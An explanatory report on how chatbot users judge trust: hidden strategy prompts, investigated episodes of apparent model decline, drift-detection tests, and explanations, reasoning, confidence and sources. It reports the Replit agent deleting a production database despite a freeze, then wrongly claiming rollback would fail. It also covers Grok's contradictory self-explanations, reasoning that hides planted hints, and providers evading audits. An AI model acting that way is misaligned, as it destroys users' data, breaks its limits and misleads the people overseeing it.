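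A summary of the training data may help a copyright holder or a researcher more than a user who has received two conflicting answers. It might state that the data included public web pages up to a certain month. To find out whether the training data covered the new phone, the user would need to search the data, which a summary doesn't allow.

### When users saw a chatbot's hidden instructions

Instructions are easier to disclose than training data because they are text most people can read. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied how users react to seeing a chatbot's instructions. Over about a month, 22 people chatted with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. They knew Day was an AI, but not that it had a strategy for each conversation.

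Day either stayed on a topic and kept asking deeper questions, or followed the user's lead, changed the subject often and acted bored. The researchers switched between these strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 people experienced a change without knowing the reason. Before each conversation, a language model read the person's earlier chats and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to that person and goals for the next chat. A second model used this material to write Day's replies.

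In interviews afterwards, participants reviewed their own conversations and read parts of other people's. The researchers then showed them their profiles and Day's memories, advice and goals. According to Yun and colleagues, this changed how all 22 saw their conversations with Day. One participant thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but Day's strategy at the time was never to go deep with anyone. Eleven people reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to influence Day.

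Before the reveal, participants struggled to tell a change of strategy from a change of mood, and some thought Day was having "an off day". As in the hidden-instruction case from the battery example, the user notices a real change but cannot see its cause, so they explain it as they would a friend's behaviour.

Participants disagreed about whether they wanted to know how Day worked. One now saw Day as "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said it didn't matter, because people can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works. A third preferred not to know, because they feared they would constantly look for tricks. Twelve wanted to set their own limits, such as telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend *translucent design*, which lets users see the current strategy and stored memories on request.

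The study measured how people saw Day, a companion chatbot, and not whether they relied on it more sensibly. It did not test whether Day's answers were correct. Most participants were in their twenties. They were shown how Day worked after the chats, so the study doesn't show how this would have changed their later use. After seeing how it worked, 16 of the 22 still credited Day with adapting to them.

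### Would access to the internals help ordinary people?

There is a good argument that most people don't need to see inside an AI system. They couldn't make use of billions of weights, and they already trust doctors and aircraft without understanding medicine or engineering, because they rely on exams, licences, inspections and accident records. Jacovi and colleagues include this kind of trust in their account, since an expert's judgment of an AI system can give other people a reason to trust it.

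Technical knowledge doesn't ensure good judgment. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models despite understanding some of the mathematics. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* Students who said they understood how language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for the rest. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .049), and the researchers didn't check whether the students really understood the models or whether lower trust made them better at spotting errors. Bansal and colleagues note that users differ in how much detail they need, so no single disclosure will suit everyone.

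The comparison with doctors and aircraft also supports giving somebody access to an AI system. Aviation inspectors can examine an aircraft's design and maintenance records, so passengers don't need to. A manufacturer also needs approval before it makes a major change. People who test AI systems often have less access. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test their models before release, and that many gave too little detail about their own tests for anyone to repeat them.

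Governments can keep test information secret too. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The refusal makes it harder for the public to judge whether the tests deserve trust, though it doesn't mean that they are poor.

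Even with better institutions, chatbot users would still have to decide whether to accept each answer. An airline passenger makes only one decision, whether to board, and the aircraft's overall safety record is enough to make it. If an inspector certified that a chatbot is right on 95% of questions about phones, that would be a good reason to use it. But someone who got one yes and one no when asking whether they can replace their phone's battery couldn't work out from the certificate which answer is right. They would need the phone's manual or some of the hidden facts about those two answers.

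## Are users right when they suspect a model was secretly changed?

Users who think a chatbot has got worse are sometimes right, but they are often wrong about the cause. Most can't check whether the company has changed the model. But in several cases since 2023, researchers compared dated versions of a model, or the company later explained what had gone wrong.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By mid-2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. According to one widely read claim, OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied this. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers, while GPT-3.5 had become better at it.

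Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version worked through the divisions. One March reply listed the possible divisors, then stated without testing them that none divided the number. The apparent loss of mathematical ability was a change in the model's usual guess.

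The programming test had a similar flaw. It checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program. The June version of GPT-4 added other text around its code, so its replies failed even if the code was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when prompted). A model gets its capabilities from months of expensive initial training. Companies then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper *fine-tuning*, which can bring out a capability or suppress it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability.

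Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the paper to include composite numbers, but GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the March version seems to have done better than that. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may be why they saw no difference in ability. Changes on other tasks were mixed. GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts but became less willing to answer sensitive ones.

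Users can be worse off even if a model keeps a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that someone whose prompts stop working gets little comfort from hearing that different prompts would still work.

### Four episodes that companies later explained

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic investigated several waves of complaints and published what they found. Two of these waves involved programming assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

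| Service | When the trouble began | When the company explained it | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Claude | 5 August 2025 | 8 September 2025, in full on 17 September | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Codex | Around 15 September 2025 | 31 October 2025 | Under 0.25% of sessions for one fault, not disclosed for the rest |
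| Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Not disclosed |

When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used an "autoswitcher" to choose between a faster model and one that reasons for longer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports a wave of complaints about inconsistent performance. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the autoswitcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some users who suspected a weaker model was answering them were therefore probably right. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

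Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that some users disliked GPT-5's colder manner, and that the backlash led OpenAI to bring back the older GPT-4o. Repairing the autoswitcher could not satisfy these users, because they had noticed a real difference between the two models, not a fault.

*Claude.* One developer, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), complained of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three faults:

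- Software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
- A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked a question in English may have seen Thai characters in the reply.
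- An error in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

If a request went to the wrong kind of server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One user could therefore get many bad answers in a row while another saw nothing unusual, and both could describe their experience accurately online. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

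In spring 2026, Claude Code users found the assistant forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. A bug made the update delete it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which a later test linked to a 3% drop in performance.

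Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not the cause. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with its account, but the company knowingly chose a default that it had found slightly less intelligent in its own tests. A user who suspected Anthropic of cutting back on reasoning would have been right. The change wasn't secret, though, because Anthropic had explained it in a message in the product.

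In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team at OpenAI reported several small causes for the complaints about Codex, but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when the system repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text. One bug made replies switch languages mid-sentence.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced a problem to a version of Codex that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. The fault was in the program around the model. Fitch says this program "quietly falls back" without an obvious error message, so users might notice only that it felt slow. A company's failure to find a cause is therefore weak evidence that users imagined the problem.

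The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves and have an interest in denying that they weakened a product on purpose. Outsiders cannot inspect the server records. Companies are also probably less likely to publish long investigations of baseless complaints, so these four episodes can't show how often users' complaints are justified.

### Why complaints alone are weak evidence

Anthropic wrote in both of its accounts that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Chance alone can give many users of a popular service a run of bad answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a million people each ask it ten questions. About 12,800 of them will get four or more wrong answers even if nothing has changed, and they have more reason to post about it than people who got ten right answers.

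Users may also give a system harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose an assistant completes 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If one in ten of a user's tasks is hard, the assistant will succeed 90.5% of the time. If half of them are hard six months later, it will succeed 72.5% of the time, even though the model is the same. The Codex team found a similar trend, with users connecting the assistant to more and more outside tools, and recommended simpler setups for better performance.

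Familiarity can also make a model seem worse than it was. During the GPT-4 dispute, Willison (2023) thought people were probably seeing more of the flaws because "the novelty has worn off". He also complained that OpenAI published no release notes. Without them, users could not tell whether the model had become worse or they were noticing more of its faults.

Online discussion makes it easier to interpret a bad answer as part of a decline. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user was glad not to be "the only one who is experiencing this", but the thread mixed several problems, as other users reported hangs or asked about an outage. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on a blog that collects complaints about AI, found Reddit users who thought Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude had all got worse in the same week. Some of the complaints were about prices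 and usage limits, which are easy to check. The rest could reflect five separate declines, but people looking for signs of decline could have written the same posts.

Even the product's name can mislead users. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats, while Codex kept a different version under the same name. A user who missed the announcement and compared the two might have suspected that OpenAI had secretly replaced the model.

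Specific symptoms are better evidence than a general impression. Neither harder requests nor a fading sense of novelty explains Thai characters in an English answer. If a fault appears whenever a conversation resumes after an hour's break, other people can try to reproduce it. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the Claude Code problems.

### How outsiders test whether a model has changed

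One changed answer is weak evidence that a model was changed, because an unchanged model's answers can also vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same model version the same questions again and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At those rates, someone who repeats 20 questions has a 43% to 77% chance of seeing at least one answer change even if the model hasn't.

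Researchers send a service the same prompts many times and compare the distribution of its answers with a reference set. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are between the two sets.

Suppose an old version answers yes to a question 70% of the time and a new one 40%. Two answers from the old version match 58% of the time, two from the new version match 52%, and an answer from the old version matches one from the new version 46%. The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would be zero if both versions said yes equally often. In a real test, chance produces some discrepancy even between identical models, so the tester has to work out how large a discrepancy could be due to chance. A tester would need about 42 answers from each version to have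 an 80% chance of detecting this change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Using several prompts reduces the number of answers needed per prompt.

The test by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried, using an average of only 10 answers per prompt. They then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. But a different distribution isn't necessarily worse. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, fine-tuned it, or added a hidden statistical mark to its text.

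The Llama weights are public, so the researchers could run the genuine model for comparison. With a closed model such as ChatGPT, outsiders can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones that somebody saved. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers share this work through community observatories that regularly collect text from each service. Its method is to check for changes in writing style.

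Comparisons over time have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and others that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) argues that one prompt and one output token may be enough to detect many changes to a model, because fine-tuning or compressing it usually alters all its weights. A test this sensitive may also detect new hardware or software that makes no difference a user would care about. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could defeat some tests by recognising their unusual prompts and sending only those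 to the genuine model.

Ordinary users have started to try similar checks. In September 2026, within days of the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, some users suspected that their requests were going to weaker models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, recommends a web page that is meant to identify the model from the "random" numbers it produces, since each model tends to favour certain numbers. The idea is sound, but the article gives no error rate. If a model fails the check, the user can't tell whether it is a different model or the genuine one producing unusual numbers.

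### How unannounced changes affect trust

In the study of the companion chatbot Day, researchers switched the chatbot's strategy without telling users. This came close to an experiment on unannounced updates, but there was no comparison group that knew about the switch, so the study can't show how much secrecy itself affected trust. To measure that, researchers would need to change a system for everyone but tell only a randomly chosen half of the users.

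Reactions to real episodes suggest that late explanations cause resentment. The developer who complained about Claude's edits wrote "we weren't imagining it" after Anthropic confirmed the faults. Willison welcomed the detail in the full account but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, said people learn to trust a certain behaviour and then "the behavior changes without you knowing". Software built on the model can then stop working properly.

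Users may not act on a change even when it is announced. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning, it added notices at startup and a visible control for changing the setting, but most users kept the lower default.

An unannounced decline in a model's quality may not reduce trust at all if users can't see the errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback followed an always-wrong chatbot about as readily as an accurate one. Programmers complained loudly about Codex and Claude Code, perhaps because they could see their programs fail.

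## Can explanations, visible reasoning and sources stand in for access?

Users who can't see inside a chatbot can ask it why it gave an answer, read its reasoning, notice how sure it sounds, open its sources, or go by what it says it can do. Most of these substitutes affect how much people trust a chatbot, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking the chatbot what went wrong

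On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the site. When users asked why, Grok replied that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). In other replies it blamed technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, or wrong answers that users had reported. Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory explanations. Grok also told an AFP reporter that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

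The reason for Grok's suspension lay in decisions and records at X, outside the model. Grok would have had that information only if its instructions or training text included it, or if a search had found it. Otherwise it could only produce a plausible explanation, and several were plausible. One of its explanations may still have been right, and Musk had an interest in playing down talk of censorship. A user who already suspected the company of steering the chatbot could easily have taken the reply about censorship as a confession.

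A month earlier, a false statement from an AI agent could have cost a user his data. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It told him that it had panicked and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. But Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes.

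Here the agent denied an ability that the product had, whereas the programmers in the WildChat conversations expected abilities that their chatbot lacked. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he knows now, but reading the guide or trying the rollback would have been a better test. The agent's claim to have panicked is also doubtful. It is what a person might say after such a mistake, and nothing in the reports suggests that anything like panic caused the deletion.

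### Can a model report its own workings?

Grok's users were asking about a company's decision, and Lemkin about a product's features. When a user asks a chatbot why it answered yes, the relevant information is at least somewhere in the model. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer it has already given. That computation may draw on whatever led to the answer or produce a plausible story from the answer alone, and the user can't tell which from the text.

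A model can also describe itself correctly without having examined itself. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its training taught it to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore follows Lindsey in requiring that a model's report of an internal state change when that state changes. Researchers test this by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without altering the text. Lindsey found that models can report such changes accurately, but not consistently, and that some of their apparent self-knowledge is invented.

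Success on these tests may not mean much for users. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, strongly disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The model was right 90% of the time when the disturbance came at the first layer, but only 38% when it came six layers later.

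A simple classifier using the model's activations identified the altered sentence 99% of the time, and 37% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance is therefore easy to detect, and a model that can report it may still be unable to explain why it answered yes to an ordinary question.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), leading models showed some knowledge of their own behaviour that an outside observer would lack, but this did not readily carry over to other models or tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports tests of 21 open models, including questions about grammar. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. During training, a model may also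 learn a behaviour before it learns to describe it. The models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) learned certain preferences well before they could report them accurately.

A model that explains a mistake well may still repeat it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short essays on happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest writer's essay was the most formal, and most of the models often attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six when given the essays without context. Its diagnosis may have been correct, but it came only after Lee revealed the answers, and each new session started with no memory of it.

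Explanations can still help users predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people who read a model's explanation were better at predicting its answer to a changed version of the question. For example, if a chatbot says it recommended a hotel because it is near the station, a user might correctly expect a different recommendation for someone travelling by car, but they couldn't tell from the explanation whether the hotel is near the station.

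### Reading the reasoning

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model computes its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, whereas a later explanation can't. But the reasoning may omit something else that influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. In the other cases, a user would see an argument for the answer without learning that the model had taken the answer from a hint.

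Users may not see the original reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. They tested both original reasoning and summaries on 125 high-school graduates, who judged whether an AI system had correctly solved difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight problems, four of which the system had solved correctly, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

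One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table's last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
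| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and 60.4% of their judgments were correct, the same as for people who saw the arguments for and against. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

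However, it isn't clear that any of these additions helped. The largest gain in accuracy over seeing the answer alone was less than 7 points. With only 25 people and about 200 judgments in each group, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 10 points.

People also used the reasoning to judge the quality of answers. They accepted 87% of answers when they said the reasoning helped them understand how the system had reached its answer, and 36% when they said it didn't. By these figures, the system was right about 55% of the time when people found the reasoning helpful and 44% of the time when they didn't. Answers with confusing reasoning were therefore slightly more likely to be wrong, but people reacted to the confusion much more strongly than the difference in accuracy justified.

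### "Thinking" that has nothing to do with the answer

Visible thinking can raise trust even if it reveals nothing about how the system produced its answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 Americans ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Some of them saw a panel displaying the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. The researchers generated the thinking with one prompt and the advice with another prompt that was the same for everyone.

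One version of the thinking emphasised emotional support and the other expertise. When a user felt guilty about not seeing their parents enough, the expertise version included a promise of "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The advice was to set aside time each week for calls or visits.

People who saw the expert version rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for people who saw no thinking. Only one of the four questions behind this score was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. People who saw the emotional version found the chatbot warmer, but did not rate it significantly higher for understanding and trust.

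Some participants took the pause as a sign of effort. One came to trust that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously", although the panel stayed up for five seconds regardless of the problem. Cox and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it, so the study shows only how the display affected people's impressions. In commercial chatbots, the displayed reasoning is usually more closely connected to the answer than it was in this study.

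### When the chatbot says how sure it is

A chatbot could warn users about likely errors by saying when it is unsure, but this works only if it says so more often when it is wrong. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, such warnings helped people when the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Lee found that the confidence scores models give their own answers can be badly wrong. Six models matched each essay to a writer and stated how sure they were. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

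| Model | Matches that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Someone who chose the model with the highest stated confidence would have picked DeepSeek V4, the least accurate. Confidence was also little help in choosing among a single model's answers, because for five of the six models it was either unrelated to whether a match was right or higher for wrong matches. An average confidence that looks accurate, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's, doesn't show that the model is more confident when it is right.

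The test used only three essays, which Lee chose because the writers' styles didn't fit their ages. Models' stated confidence may be more accurate on ordinary factual questions. Researchers quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* still recommend asking a chatbot how sure it is about important answers. They consider low stated confidence a good sign that the answer can't be trusted, even though chatbots tend to be too confident. A user who follows this advice should still check important answers when the chatbot says it is sure.

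Experiments on how people use warnings about an AI's uncertainty have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In one, expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance. In another, highlighting according to confidence helped people catch errors. In a third, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but did not reliably help people follow right answers and reject wrong ones.

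Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. The reason is that if a system accurately marks ten answers as 70% likely to be right, a user knows to expect about three errors among them, but not which answers are wrong.

### Sources and notes about them

Unlike explanations and visible reasoning, sources let a user check the answer without relying on the chatbot's account of itself. They helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, although most participants never opened a link.

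Notes on what the sources do and don't support may help users who wouldn't check for themselves. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents that covered the question well. The other came from the model's memory or covered only part of the topic. The workers then saw the same answers with notes about their sources, the support for each statement, or missing information, and chose again.

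Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. In the rest, they either trusted the worse answer more or trusted both equally. Some chose the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored the sources when a question was a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

This is a large improvement, but the notes made the choice easy, and one stated that an answer "has no traceable origin". The researchers produced the worse answers themselves and made sure every note was true, whereas a chatbot might not recognise that its sources are poor. Six of the workers also made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

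### PaperTrail: lower trust, the same reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave users much more detail about sources. Their system, PaperTrail, splits a chatbot's answers and the research papers behind them into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on human missions to Mars, using PaperTrail for one and a chatbot with ordinary source links for the other. Participants could question the chatbot about four papers on the subject and had about 20 minutes for each draft.

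| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly with PaperTrail, but reliance did not change significantly. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the AI's draft that people kept, so someone who replaced 50 words of a 200-word draft would score 0.75.

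Lack of time probably explains part of this. Over half of the participants mentioned it, and many complained that the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail also marked claims in the chatbot's answers rather than in the separate draft that participants were editing. Someone who saw errors could become suspicious of the model without learning which sentences of the draft to change.

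The experiment can't show whether people should have changed more. The reliance score doesn't take accuracy into account, so rewriting several correct sentences would lower it far more than correcting one important error. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret, because people may have noticed real weaknesses in the model or been annoyed by a crowded screen. The researchers asked them to rate the AI model, not the interface, but people who found PaperTrail harder to use also tended to trust the model less.

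With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, this relationship almost disappeared (0.06). This might mean that people were judging individual claims instead of going by their general impression, but confirming that would have required checking the edits for accuracy.

### Telling users what the system can do

A system could also help users by describing its abilities when they become relevant. Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Conversational Agents*, tested this with a speaking agent that helps people choose recipes. They recruited 56 people and analysed results from 52, who each had three conversations with the agent.

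In one version, the agent just asked people to repeat themselves when it didn't understand. In the other, it explained what it had understood and what it could do. For example, after a user named several preferences one at a time, it said they could give more than one at once. The user did so, and the agent found no recipe that matched.

After each conversation, participants rated whether the agent had each of six abilities. It had four and lacked two, one of which was filtering recipes by season. The researchers scored these ratings from −6 (all wrong) to 6 (all right) to measure how accurate participants' mental models of the agent were.

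| | After the first conversation | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 2.65 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| Agent that described its abilities | 2.38 | 2.46 | 3.73 |

Both groups improved significantly, with no significant difference between them. People who heard about the agent's abilities did speak in longer sentences, averaging 5.6 words compared with 4.8 in the other group. The study was probably too small to detect a difference of less than about 1.5 points in mental model scores. The agent also mentioned an ability only when it was relevant, so some participants may have heard little about the six abilities in the questionnaire.

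People learned about an ability mainly by using it. In 70% of cases where they had encountered an ability, they said they knew the agent had it. They found it harder to learn what the agent couldn't do. When asked about the two abilities it lacked, they most often answered "I do not know", and some guessed from what else it could do. One participant reasoned that an agent that could find recipes for a time of day should also be able to filter them by season.

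The recipe agent gave people fairly quick feedback, because they could ask for something and see whether it worked. A user can't as easily test a chatbot's claim to have read a document. A description of abilities is also useful only if it is true. Replit's guide described the rollback correctly, but its agent said a rollback wouldn't work.

### Which substitutes help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

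| Substitute | Is it true to the system? | Does it help people tell right answers from wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's account of its error | Sometimes, but users can't tell when | No good evidence |
| Visible reasoning | Partly, but it can omit what drove the answer | Possibly, but the evidence is weak |
| Stated confidence | It depends on the model and the task | Yes, if it is lower when the answer is wrong |
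| Sources | They show evidence for the answer, not how the model produced it | Yes, if they are good |
| Statements of abilities | Often, if they come from the company's guide, but less reliably from the chatbot | Not tested |

The evidence of benefit to users is strongest for sources, even though they reveal the least about the model. A source can contradict an answer, which an explanation written to support that answer seldom does. Showing arguments for and against an answer at least gives people a reason to reject it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw such arguments accepted wrong answers least often, but the experiment was too small to establish that the arguments help.

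Some substitutes for access have so far only raised or lowered trust. The expert "thinking" made people rate a chatbot more highly, although its advice was the same. PaperTrail made researchers more wary but did not measurably change how much of the AI's text they kept. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured whether people accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones.
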